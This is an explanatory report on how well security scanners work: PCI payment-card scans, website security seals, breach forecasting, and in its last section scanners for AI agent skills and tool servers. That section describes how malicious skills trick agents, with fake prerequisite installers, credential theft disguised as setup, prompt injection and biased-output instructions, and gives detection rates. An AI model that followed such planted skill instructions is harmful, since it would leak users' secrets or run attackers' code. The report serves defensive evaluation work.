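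The services missed most of the flaws in the shop's own application. Scanner2 detected two of the eight, and the other services detected none. One of the two was cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in customer's browser send the shop a request the customer never intended. The paper's introduction says that no approved vendor detected this flaw, but the detailed results show that Scanner2 did and required a fix. Part of the difficulty is that vendors must avoid disrupting the live shops they scan. A member of the council told the researchers that this makes some flaws hard to test from outside.

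A website's encryption certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. BuggyCart presented a certificate for a different domain name, which helps an attacker intercept customers' traffic. The flaw scores 5.3, so the shop should have failed. Scanner1 and Scanner4, which share an engine, and Scanner6 all detected the flaw, but they rated it low and certified the shop. The shared engine also gave a low rating to a weak encryption method with a score of 7.5.

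PCI SSC (2017) allows a vendor to lower a published score if it disagrees with the score or can confirm that the risk is lower in a particular shop, but the vendor should consider that shop's own systems and not rely on general assumptions. The six services scanned BuggyCart without any human involvement, so it is hard to see how they could have made that shop-specific judgment.

BuggyCart's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. This flaw has no CVSS score, but the guidelines make it an automatic failure. All six services detected it, but only Scanner2 and Scanner5 required a fix. The other four listed it as a minor issue and certified the shop despite the rule.

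A shop can also seek an official waiver by disputing a finding, arguing that it is a false alarm or that another protection, such as a firewall, reduces the risk. At Tenable, a scanning company, a certified security engineer accepts or rejects each dispute. Some disputes are justified. Scanner2, for example, mistakenly reported an SQL injection flaw because a hidden field in BuggyCart's currency menu repeated whatever the scanner sent. The researchers altered the shop to satisfy Scanner2 instead of disputing the finding, so their experiment did not test how readily vendors grant waivers.

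The scanners had failed to detect most of the flaws left in the certified shops. If Scanner1 and Scanner4 had enforced the guidelines on everything they detected, they would have left 13 flaws instead of 18. Scanner5 would have left 14 instead of 15. Enforcing the rules on existing findings is still easier than improving detection, since it requires no new technology. By the researchers' count, five of the six services had certified the shop despite findings that should have made it fail.

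### Violations in live shops

Rahaman and colleagues also examined 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They could not attack real businesses as they had attacked BuggyCart, so they wrote a scanner with 17 gentle checks, none of which attempted SQL injection or cross-site scripting. It found at least one violation on 1,135 sites (94%), and on 1,031 (86%) it found one that should have disqualified the site.

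The most common disqualifying violation, found on 760 sites, was loading a script from another domain without checking that it hadn't been altered. Whether this should disqualify a site is debatable, since only Scanner2 made the researchers fix it, and the paper's summary of the guidelines lists code from outside domains among the things a shop only has to justify. But 520 sites, or 43%, had two or more disqualifying violations, so at least that many should have failed even if this one isn't counted.

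Some of the other violations were serious. The researchers found 169 sites that did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection and 59 with a database port open to the internet. Another 112 appeared to run a vulnerable version of a remote login program. That figure may be too high, because the scanner relied on version numbers. Tenable lists this as a typical cause of false alarms, since a supplier can add a security patch to an older version.

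Some evidence also suggests that the scans work where vendors both detect a flaw and insist on a fix. The fixes for every service had removed BuggyCart's default database password and its browsable directories, and the survey found neither problem on any of the 1,203 sites. In contrast, no service had detected the unencrypted connection, and 14% of the sites had that flaw. The comparison is only suggestive because the survey could try the default password only on the few sites with an open database, and it looked for browsable directories in just one place on each site.

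The researchers did not see the sites' scan reports. They assumed that most sites had passed, because banks require it, but they also suggested that some banks may not examine the reports properly. Other sites may have changed after their last scan. The 86% therefore measures how well scans, questionnaires and banks together enforced the rules, and some violations may not be due to scanner failures.

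### If the standard is only a minimum

Defenders of the standard can reply that the council behind it never promised security. In version 4.0.1, as reproduced in EdrawMind's *PCI DSS (Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard) Mind Map*, the council describes its requirements as a "minimum set". A retailer can be officially compliant and still suffer a breach, as Target did in 2013.

The reply is a reasonable defense of the standard, but it does not explain the results on BuggyCart. The flaws that had to be fixed came from the council's own rules, so shops certified with those flaws fell below the minimum. PCI DSS already prohibits SQL injection flaws, openly accessible databases and stored security codes. Rahaman and colleagues therefore considered the standard comprehensive and attributed the problem to its enforcement. Another prohibition would not help a shop whose scanner misses violations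 of the existing ones.

The researchers were optimistic that enforcement could improve, because a single council approves all the vendors. The council told them that it keeps changing its test sites so that vendors can't learn the answers, and that it warns or removes vendors after customer complaints. It also passed the paper on to the companies that run the sites. But some shops may prefer a lenient vendor, which gives vendors a commercial incentive that stricter approval would have to overcome.

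If the standard is a minimum, compliance with it is not evidence that a shop has no serious flaws. A bank or business partner that wants such evidence needs another source, such as a penetration test, in which a person actively tries to break in. PCI SSC compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to picking the lock.

A minimum is still worth enforcing. Even Scanner3, the weakest service, required the researchers to set a password on a database that anyone on the internet could have entered, although it let them leave the database open to outside connections. But a passing scan does not establish that the shop meets the minimum, because the scan covers few of the requirements and can miss violations of the ones it does cover. The owner can truthfully say that an approved vendor scanned the shop and reported nothing it treats as a failure.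 To say that the shop complies with PCI DSS, the owner also needs truthful answers to the questionnaire and a scanner that detects the violations it should.

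## Predictive value: whether certified sites are breached less

A certified shop can have serious flaws, as BuggyCart did, and still never suffer a breach, because attackers may not find the flaws or may not look for them. A customer entering a card number cares about breaches, so a certificate would be useful to that customer if certified shops suffered clearly fewer breaches than other shops, even if the scan behind it missed half the flaws.

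### What predictive value measures

The predictive value of a pass is how far it changes the probability of a breach. In this invented example, 10,000 shops take cards online for a year:

| | Breach | No breach | Total | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 | 1.0% |
| Not certified | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| All shops | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 | 1.2% |

A customer who knows nothing about a shop should estimate its risk of a breach at 1.2%. Learning that the shop is certified lowers that estimate only to 1.0%, because most shops are certified. Certified shops have half the risk of the others but account for two thirds of the breaches, so a long list of breached shops that were certified doesn't show that certificates are worthless.

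Predictive value differs from detection rate. A scanner could report every flaw on a website and still have little predictive value if most attackers got in with stolen passwords. If only careful shops bought the scan, certified shops could be breached less often even if the scanner reported no flaws. The certificate would then help customers choose a shop, but buying one would not make a shop safer.

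### Security seals on shopping sites

*Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten companies that sell security seals. A seal is an image on a website that tells visitors a security company has scanned the site and found no problems. The seals cost between $84 and $2,388 a year, and the sellers advertised them mainly as a way to increase sales.

The researchers built a web shop with twelve flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the sellers. The sellers' scanners found between 0% and 45.5% of the flaws. The two that found nothing only listed open ports and checked for certain files, which is not an adequate test of a web application. Half of the scanners missed a textbook SQL injection flaw, and all eight missed the same four flaws. Rahaman and colleagues later took a similar approach with BuggyCart.

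Three general web scanners did somewhat better on the same shop, finding between 45.5% and 54.5%. Van Goethem and colleagues suggested that seal sellers may tune their scanners to avoid false alarms, which can cause a paying customer's site to lose its seal.

The researchers also asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to test them by hand, and nine agreed. With one working day per site, the testers found severe flaws, such as SQL injection or cross-site scripting, in seven of the nine. They could also order goods or services at prices they chose from three of the four web shops tested. Another certified shop returned a database error when the researchers wrote to ask for permission, because their message contained an apostrophe.

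These results show that a site with a seal can have severe flaws that a moderately motivated attacker would find in a day, but not how common such sites are. Nine volunteers out of 1,000 may be unusual, and even if they were a random sample, finding seven flawed sites would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The testers also examined no sites without seals, which might have done just as badly.

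For a comparison, the researchers matched 2,238 sites that had seals with 2,238 that did not. Each pair belonged to the same category, such as shopping, and the two sites were within ten places of each other in a ranking by popularity. A program visited up to eleven pages on each site and looked for nine indicators of good or bad security practice. Three of the nine differed significantly:

| Security practice | Sites with seals | Sites without seals |
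|---|---|---|
| Cookies that scripts cannot read (HttpOnly) | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Hidden tokens that block forged requests | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| A setting that stops other sites from displaying the page in a frame | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Two of the three differences favored the sites without seals, and Van Goethem and colleagues fairly concluded that the two groups did not differ systematically. The evidence does not show that sites with seals were less careful. The difference that favored sites with seals was the largest of the three, and it concerned the practice that Vasek and Moore had earlier linked to fewer compromises of some kinds. Sites with seals also did better on a fourth indicator, the use of cookies that browsers send only over encrypted connections, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

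All nine are indicators of care rather than of breaches, and a site can lack all of these protections and never be attacked. If care does reduce breaches, the comparison gives little reason to expect a large difference in breach rates between the two groups.

### How a seal can help attackers

Attackers can also use a seal to find sites with unfixed flaws. Most of the sellers hide the image if a site doesn't fix a flaw in time. A customer is unlikely to notice a missing image, but a program that visits the site every day can detect the change. Van Goethem and colleagues ran such a program on 8,302 sites for two months. The seal appeared or disappeared on 333 sites and stayed hidden the whole time on another 189.

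A missing seal may only mean that the site has stopped paying. But for three of the sellers, the researchers could distinguish former customers from current ones with unfixed flaws, and they identified 104 sites that were probably vulnerable. An attacker could then buy a seal for their own site, record the scanner's requests and repeat them against one of the 104 to find the flaw. The study showed that this was feasible but did not report that criminals had done it.

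Dishonest site owners could also hide flaws from the sellers' scanners, which all connected from recognizable addresses. Two extra lines in the web server's settings would send a scanner to a harmless page while customers saw the flawed shop. Even a fraudulent copy of a shop could display a working seal from any of the ten sellers. The seal therefore has less predictive value than the scan behind it, because a customer can't tell whether the seller scanned the real site.

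### Breaches after a clean assessment

Target, a large American retailer, was breached after passing a much more thorough check than a seal scan. The security company Trustwave certified on 20 September 2013 that Target complied with the payment-card standard, according to written answers that Target's chief financial officer gave to the Senate (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). From 27 November to 18 December, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards used in Target's stores. They also took contact details for up to 70 million people.

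The attackers had entered Target's network with a supplier's login. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that relied on press coverage and expert analyses, traces the login to a refrigeration contractor whose employees had received infected emails at least two months before the breach. The attackers may therefore already have had a valid login when Trustwave certified Target. They moved from a less sensitive part of the network to the cash registers, apparently because Target had not isolated its most sensitive systems. Target's security software raised alarms as the attackers installed malware, but Target's staff did not respond.

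A scan of Target's public systems could not have revealed that someone had stolen a contractor's password. An on-site assessment could have examined how Target isolated its network and handled alarms, but its findings would have covered only conditions in September.

*Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), an investigation by the Minneapolis Star Tribune, identified at least six other companies that had suffered breaches after clean reviews from Trustwave. One was the payment processor Heartland, which lost nearly 130 million records in a theft that began about two months after its review. Heartland's chairman told the newspaper that the assessors had overlooked an entire data center, but he doubted that a correct assessment would have prevented the theft.

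Assessors certified the supermarket chain Hannaford while an intrusion into its network was still in progress. According to the opening statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), Hannaford received its certificate on 28 February 2008, the day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network.

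These cases show that certified companies can still be breached, but they can't show whether such companies are breached less often than others, because Trustwave had performed thousands of assessments and most were not followed by any known problem. The newspaper could not calculate a breach rate, since Visa and Mastercard keep the lists of merchants and their assessors secret.

### The argument that no compliant company suffers a breach

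According to Vijayan (2015), the payment industry council behind the standard has responded to such cases by arguing that a fully compliant company cannot be breached, so a breached company cannot have been compliant. Stated like this, the argument is circular, because no breach could count against the standard.

Verizon, which both assesses companies for compliance and investigates breaches, has offered evidence for the claim. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015) states that in ten years of investigations, its forensics team had not found a single company compliant at the time of its breach. To conclude from this that compliance protects companies, one has to accept three premises:

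1. Companies that have not suffered a breach comply more often.
2. Investigators judge a breached company as they would judge any other.
3. The breaches that Verizon investigates are typical.

Full compliance is rare even among companies with no known breach. In interim assessments, Verizon found only 7.5% of companies fully compliant in 2012, 11.1% in 2013 and 20% in 2014. Suppose 10% of all companies comply and compliance makes no difference to breaches. The chance of finding no compliant company among ten breached ones would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Among fifty, it would be about 0.5%. A decade of investigations probably included many more than ten companies, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Either compliance protects companies, or something about the investigations makes breached companies look less compliant.

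Hindsight could have that effect, because an investigator knows that someone broke in, can follow the attacker's route, and needs to find only one unmet requirement. If a company satisfied each of the 340 items on the longest payment-card questionnaire 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all of them at once only about 3% of the time. A thorough enough search would then find a violation at almost any company, breached or not. A routine assessment is less thorough because it covers only a sample of sites, devices and systems.

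The verdict also has financial consequences. Target said in its annual report, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach*, that its liability depended partly on whether its payment system had complied with the standard. It expected the card networks' investigator to claim that the system had not complied. CBS News reported that Target planned to dispute such claims and thought settlements likely. Both sides had an interest in the answer, so neither side's verdict is good evidence by itself.

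Selection bias is harder to assess. Verizon's investigators see only the breaches that someone discovers and asks them to examine. Careful companies will be overrepresented among these cases if they detect more breaches, but underrepresented if most of their breaches are small enough to handle themselves.

Comparing how fully breached and other organizations complied is more informative than claiming that no breached company complied. In a release about its first compliance report, from 2010, Verizon described breached organizations as 50% less likely to be compliant. Taken literally, this means some breached organizations were compliant, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim unless Verizon measured compliance differently. According to Professional Security, Verizon's 2017 report found that breached organizations had lower compliance with ten of the standard's twelve principal requirements.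 This suggests following the standard helps, although hindsight could also have lowered these scores.

Even if full compliance prevented every breach, customers could not conclude that certified companies are safe. The council's technology chief explains that compliance describes a company "for that moment in time", and that some breaches begin in systems nobody assessed (Goodspeed, 2017, *Council CTO on Verizon's Payment Security Report*). Verizon found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. But customers can see only the certificate, and Target, Heartland and Hannaford were all breached despite having one.

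### Forecasting breaches from outside

A fair test would use measurements from before each breach. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) did this, though it did not use security certification. It used 258 measurements of each organization's network, taken from outside without the organization's cooperation. Some recorded poor management, such as invalid encryption certificates or mail servers that would forward anyone's messages. Others used public blacklists to track how much spam, phishing and hostile scanning came from the network, and how long each bad period lasted.

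The researchers then used more than 1,000 publicly reported security incidents from August 2013 to December 2014. They trained a program on the earlier incidents and on randomly chosen organizations with no reported incident, then tested it on later incidents. The program gave each organization a risk score between 0 and 1. With a suitable cutoff, it flagged 90% of the organizations that went on to have a reported incident and 10% of the others. Forecasts up to a year ahead worked about as well as forecasts one month ahead.

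How much a flag means depends on the base rate, which Liu and colleagues put far below 1%. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 organizations will have an incident:

| | Incident | No incident | Total | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 | 0.9% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 | 0.01% |

More than 99% of the flagged organizations would have no incident, so a flag is a poor predictor of whether any one of them will have one. But their risk would be about eighty times that of unflagged organizations. An insurer that covers thousands of companies could make good use of this difference.

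The result probably overstates how well the method measures care. The comparison organizations came from a worldwide register of network owners, many of them presumably small and obscure, while the victims were prominent enough for someone to report the incident. When a hosting company ran the victim's website, the researchers sometimes had to measure the hosting company's whole network instead. The program may therefore have learned partly to recognize large or well-known networks. The incidents also included vandalized web pages and attacks that overloaded a site, so the forecasts covered more than data theft.

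Two of the researchers worked for QuadMetrics, which had a commercial interest in such forecasts. Karir, Liu and colleagues said in a presentation also titled *Cloudy With a Chance of Breach* that the intended users included insurers setting premiums and companies checking their suppliers.

Still, a graded measurement might predict breaches better than a certificate, because the company being measured can't choose a lenient assessor and repeated observations can show how quickly it fixes problems. When the researchers tested each group of measurements alone, the group that included the length and frequency of bad periods predicted incidents best. The measurements of poor management predicted them worst, although they improved predictions a lot when combined with the others. A scan that only looks for faulty settings on one day would miss most of this information.

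A score also preserves differences that a yes-or-no result discards. With a cutoff of 0.85, the program flagged four of the five largest breaches that Liu and colleagues listed for 2014, although for the bank JP Morgan it used the score of a hosting company. It missed Target, which scored 0.84. A pass alone would have been reassuring, but Target scored almost the same as Home Depot, which the program flagged at 0.85.

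This doesn't prove that scores beat certificates, because the researchers did not test both on the same organizations.

### Security tools in hospitals

Adopting more security technology is not necessarily associated with fewer breaches either. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches, and counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had adopted. In their model, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period, the opposite of what they had expected.

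The technologies may not have caused any of these breaches. Hospitals with more data to protect may buy more tools, and a hospital that monitors its systems closely may discover breaches that another would miss.

Angst and colleagues proposed that the benefit of security technology depends on how a hospital adopts it. A "symbolic" adopter buys it largely to satisfy regulators and the public, while a "substantive" adopter builds it into daily work. A statistical model divided the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. In the group the researchers called symbolic, more security technology was associated with a rising likelihood of breaches. In the substantive group, the increase over time was not statistically significant.

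The distinction could also explain why a shop with a seal may be no more careful than its neighbors, since the owner can buy a seal without changing how anyone maintains the site. But the study is weak evidence for the distinction, because nobody observed how the hospitals used their tools. The model formed the groups from the breach records, so one group would be expected to have more breaches. Hospital characteristics helped predict the groups, with small, old and for-profit hospitals more likely to be in the symbolic group, but those characteristics could affect breaches in other ways.

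### Why the link is hard to measure

None of these studies compares the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies, so there is only weak evidence either way on whether a certificate predicts fewer breaches. The evidence about what scans miss is a much stronger reason not to rely on certificates.

One obstacle is that breaches are rare. If 1% of uncertified shops were breached each year and certification halved that risk, researchers would have to follow about 4,700 shops of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At those rates, the 2,238 pairs of sites in the seal study would produce about 22 breaches among uncertified sites and 11 among certified ones, with only about an even chance that the difference would be significant.

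The records are also incomplete. Liu and colleagues believed that security incidents were "vastly under reported". Certified companies would appear less safe than they are if they discovered or disclosed more of their breaches than other companies did, and safer than they are if they disclosed fewer for fear of losing their certificates.

Certified companies may also attract more attacks. More than a third of the sites with seals were shops, which hold the payment details that thieves want, and payment-card rules set the strictest assessments for businesses with the most card transactions. Certification could halve a large retailer's risk and still leave it higher than an uncertified corner shop's. Certification could also look more effective than it is if companies that were already careful are more willing to pay for it. Matching companies by size and type, as the seal study did, only partly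 removes these biases.

Most flaws never lead to a breach. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws, according to a VulnCheck figure that Clubic reported in 2026. At that rate, fixing 50 recorded flaws chosen at random would remove, on average, less than one that attackers use. Scanners that concentrate on well-known flaws may catch a larger share of the dangerous ones. But the figure covers recorded flaws in published software, so it doesn't measure how likely attackers are to exploit a mistake in an online shop's own code.

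The detection rate therefore doesn't measure predictive value. A scanner that finds half of all flaws might find nearly all of the ones attackers use, or very few of them. Visa and Mastercard are well placed to test whether certified sites are breached less, because they hold the lists of merchants and assessors and have investigators examine breaches. They could compare the breach rates of certified merchants and others of the same size and type, using only assessments completed before any breach.

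## Scanning an agent's components: skills and tool servers

Most studies of agent scanners measure detection, which is simpler than measuring whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Researchers mix known malicious skills or tool servers with harmless ones and count how many of each a scanner flags. The results vary widely, even for the same scanner, and a pass can mean that the risk is five times lower or hardly lower at all.

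### Four ways to scan a harmless skill

Suppose the company gives its mail agent a skill for tracking parcels. The skill's instructions first tell the agent to download and run a setup program from the courier's website. Then, whenever a customer asks about a delivery, the agent runs a script. The script reads the company's access key for the courier's service from an environment variable, sends the key and the parcel number to the courier's server, and prints the delivery date. The skill is harmless, and each step is common.

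A pattern matcher would probably flag the parcel skill twice, once for reading an environment variable and once for downloading and running a program. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) started with 115,209 published pattern-matching rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. Pattern matching is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it ignores what a skill is for and misses harmful instructions whose wording matches no rule. In their test, one set of general malware rules raised a median of 55 alerts on harmless skills and 54.5 on malicious ones.

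Data tracing, also called taint tracking, would mark the parcel skill's access key as sensitive when the script reads it, follow the key into the request, and report that a secret leaves the machine. The report would be correct, but most programs identify themselves to online services by sending a key, and tracing can't determine whether the recipient is entitled to it. Tracing does avoid some false alarms, because it reports nothing when a script reads a key but never sends it. However, it would miss a leak if a skill's instructions told the agent to paste the key into a reply, because no code would carry the data.

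A language model can read the instructions and the script together. SkillSpector, which covers 68 patterns in 17 categories according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, offers this as an optional step. For the parcel skill, a model could reasonably conclude that a courier's key belongs on the courier's server. But it can't check the setup program, which is on the courier's website and not in the skill. The verdict also depends on which model the scanner uses and may change from one run to the next.

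The fourth method is to run the skill in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and record what happens. Truong-Le and colleagues gave each skill to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in a container with no real accounts or passwords. The agent had one attempt of up to five minutes, using harmless invented inputs, while other programs logged its commands, network traffic and file changes. It was told to skip anything dangerous, such as running unknown code from the internet, and to write down what it skipped and why.

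In a trial of the parcel skill, this agent would skip the setup program, and the tracking script would send the courier a dummy key and receive an error. The trial would therefore reveal little about what happens with a real key. A sandbox can also miss a malicious step that waits for a certain date, file or request. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that observing no malicious behavior in a trial is not enough to conclude that a skill is benign.

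### The same instruction in an honest and a malicious skill

The parcel skill's setup step is hard for any of these methods to judge, because malicious skills contain the same kind of instruction. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. In 607 of them (86%), the user or agent first had to install a fake prerequisite. For example, the "Prerequisites" section of a skill called google-workspace told the agent to download and run a program named openclaw-agent. Other attackers disguise password theft as login setup, or the copying of private files as synchronizing the agent's context.

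The two setup steps differ in who controls the web address, what the downloaded program does, and whether the task needs that program. None of this is in the instruction, so a rule that checks only the instruction must flag both skills or pass both.

Combining several methods doesn't always solve the problem. Truong-Le and colleagues built a system that gives a language model a skill's text, pattern matches and sandbox records. The system wrongly flagged a skill called research-lookup, which, like the parcel skill, downloads a setup program from a known supplier and uses an access key. Its report described the download both as a benign setup instruction, with 100% confidence, and as remote code execution, with 92% confidence. The final verdict was "malware", even though the sandbox evidence was below the system's threshold for malicious behavior.

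Some kinds of warning hardly distinguish suspicious skills from acceptable ones. In the ClawHub data that Koc and colleagues analyzed, SkillSpector reported possible data exfiltration, the unauthorized export of data, in 2.9% of the skills that the marketplace's review had rated clean (1,196 skills) and 3.9% of those it had rated suspicious (996 skills). A skill that summarizes email and sends the summary to a channel the user has chosen is meant to move private data. Warnings about dangerous code execution were more informative, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

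The skills.sh marketplace uses a scanner made by the security company Snyk, and this scanner has a similar problem. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined 954 popular skills from the marketplace. Snyk had flagged 326 of them, including 169 whose only warning was that they read content from third parties. The warning is accurate, since a web page can contain a prompt injection, but it applies to every skill that reads web pages. A manager would lose many useful skills by rejecting all those with this warning, but might overlook a case that mattered after learning to ignore it.

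A scanner could get some of the missing context from the software project that a skill belongs to. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language-model scanner had flagged as risky. They then gave a language model excerpts from the skill, the project's documentation and up to three of its other files, and asked whether the skill fitted the project. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

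This is good evidence that many of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't establish that only 0.52% of the flagged skills were malicious. An attacker can write reassuring documentation, and the model saw at most 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's documentation, and at most 100 lines from each other file. Two researchers checked a random sample of the projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. With a sample that small, up to about 15% of the flagged cases could still be malicious.

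### How often scanners agree

Three studies from 2026 compared the verdicts of several scanners on the same skills:

| | Koc and colleagues | Xiong and Zhang | Holzbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | ClawHub | ClawHub | skills.sh |
| Scanners | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Skills that all the scanners examined | 67,453 (about 98%) | 61,990 | 27,111 |
| Skills with at least one flag | 35,600 | 24,148 | 8,402 |
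| Skills with exactly one flag | 29,153 | Not given | 6,032 |
| Skills that every scanner flagged | 468 | 446 | 33 |

In Koc and colleagues' data, 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner, and all three scanners flagged 0.69% of the whole collection. In Holzbauer and colleagues' comparison, which used March data, 72% of the flagged skills had only one flag, and all five scanners flagged 0.12% of the collection. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that its three scanners disagreed on 23,702 skills. Its data came from the same marketplace as Koc and colleagues' data, about three weeks apart, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

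Part of this disagreement arises because the scanners flag skills at very different rates. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector flagged 49% of skills, VirusTotal 8% and a pattern-based scanner 7%. All three could therefore have flagged the same skill in at most about 7% of cases, however accurate they were. If each had flagged skills at random at those rates, about 167 skills would have received all three flags. The actual number was 468, nearly three times as many. SkillSpector raised 26,527 of the 29,153 single flags, so the 81.9% mostly reflects skills that SkillSpector flags and the other two pass.

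The scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal checks files using dozens of antivirus products and lists of known bad addresses, while SkillSpector looks for instructions and permissions that could be dangerous when given to an agent. If a skill contains no known malware but gives an agent far too much power, SkillSpector should flag it and VirusTotal should pass it, and both results would be correct.

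### What disagreement cannot show

Even when two scanners look for the same thing, their disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Suppose scanner A flags 10 of 100 skills and scanner B flags a different 10, so their results don't overlap at all. If all 20 flagged skills are malicious and the rest are harmless, each scanner has found half of the malicious skills with no false alarms. If only A's 10 are malicious, A has classified every skill correctly, while B has missed all the malicious skills and raised 10 false alarms. If none of the 20 is malicious, every flag from both scanners is a false alarm.

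Agreement between scanners doesn't prove they are accurate either, because they can miss the same problems, as they did on WackoPicko, or raise the same false alarm. Measuring accuracy requires an independent check, and ClawHub's own verdicts don't provide one. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and SkillSpector had flagged only 14. But a language model reached nearly all of those 206 verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so 150 of 206 is not a detection rate.

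Xiong and Zhang therefore had people check a sample. They started with 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to the version that the scanners had examined, and drew 180 of them. Two reviewers with experience in software security labeled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they differed. They decided that 69 of the 180 raised a concern serious enough for a person to review. After weighting the sample to represent all 276 skills, Xiong and Zhang obtained these rates:

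| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Pattern-based scanner | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

Reviewers judged that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged still needed review. Combining scanners would have helped little in this sample. The published rates imply that the language-model scanner found 61% of the skills needing review and that all three together found about 65%. The other two scanners mostly added false alarms. Koc and colleagues, however, concluded from the low overlap in their own data that marketplaces should combine scanners, since each covers a different kind of risk.

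These rates may not hold for the whole marketplace, because the 276 skills had to be at least three months old and unchanged since, which excluded many others. The reviewers' standard was also much broader than malice, which puts VirusTotal at a disadvantage because it scans mainly for malware. Its detection rate for malware alone could be far higher than 25%.

### Detection rates for tool servers

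In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious tool servers they had generated, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. The first scanner, mcp-scan, mainly examines the descriptions of a server's tools and how data could flow between them. It detected only four of the servers, all with misleading tool descriptions.

The second scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read a server's source code and settings. It detected all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only two of the ten whose tools returned harmful output. It detected none of the ten with a deceptive name or description, such as those posing as a well-known company's official server, even though an agent relies on this text to choose its tools.

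Mcp-scan also has to start a server to examine it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A company that scans an unfamiliar server this way should do it on an isolated machine. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server, and its results varied between runs.

Zhao and colleagues built their servers from a small stock of parts, including only five malicious launch commands, so the ten servers in each category were not ten independent tests. They ran AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since surpassed. They included no harmless servers, so the results give no false positive rate.

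### Detection rates for skills

Researchers have tested skill scanners on much larger collections. Guo and colleagues used 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Most of the malicious skills came from a language model that inserted attacks into legitimate skills, and the researchers kept an attack only if it worked when an agent ran the skill in a sandbox. They tested nine scanners in twelve configurations, including these:

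| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, without a language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% |

The scanners that found most of the malicious skills also flagged at least 15% of the harmless ones. Snyk and VirusTotal raised few false alarms but missed most of the malicious skills. Skill Security Scan flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones, so in this collection a skill it passed was slightly more likely to be malicious than one it flagged.

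Attacks in plain language were harder to find than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99% of the skills with malicious code but 75% of those with malicious instructions. Cisco's scanner, without a language model, detected 47% and 19%. Both AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-assisted scanner found only about a third of the skills that made an agent insert biased or false content into its answers. The instructions in these skills don't look unusual, because ordinary skills also tell an agent what role to take and how to reply.

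The choice of test skills matters as much as the choice of scanner. VirusTotal's detection rate was about 66 percentage points higher on the 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces than on the full collection, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. But 81% of those skills came from two accounts, and most delivered conventional malware, which antivirus products are good at recognizing. A buyer who saw only the marketplace result would expect VirusTotal to find most malicious skills, but it would no longer do so once attackers changed their approach.

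Truong-Le and colleagues' comparison from November 2026 was far smaller. They set aside 140 skills, 80 malicious and 60 presumed harmless, for the final test:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default settings | 73 (91%) | 33 (55%) |
| Cisco, with a small language model | 68 (85%) | 40 (67%) |
| General malware rules (YARA) | 73 (91%) | 49 (82%) |
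| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 (33%) | 17 (28%) |
| The researchers' system, skill text only | 54 (68%) | 21 (35%) |
| The same, with pattern matches | 28 (35%) | 3 (5%) |
| The same, with sandbox records | 63 (79%) | 5 (8%) |
| The same, with both | 68 (85%) | 5 (8%) |

The last four rows are experimental versions of a single system, not separate products. Sandbox records helped most, raising detection and cutting false alarms. Pattern matches alone made the system flag so few skills that it missed nearly two thirds of the malicious ones.

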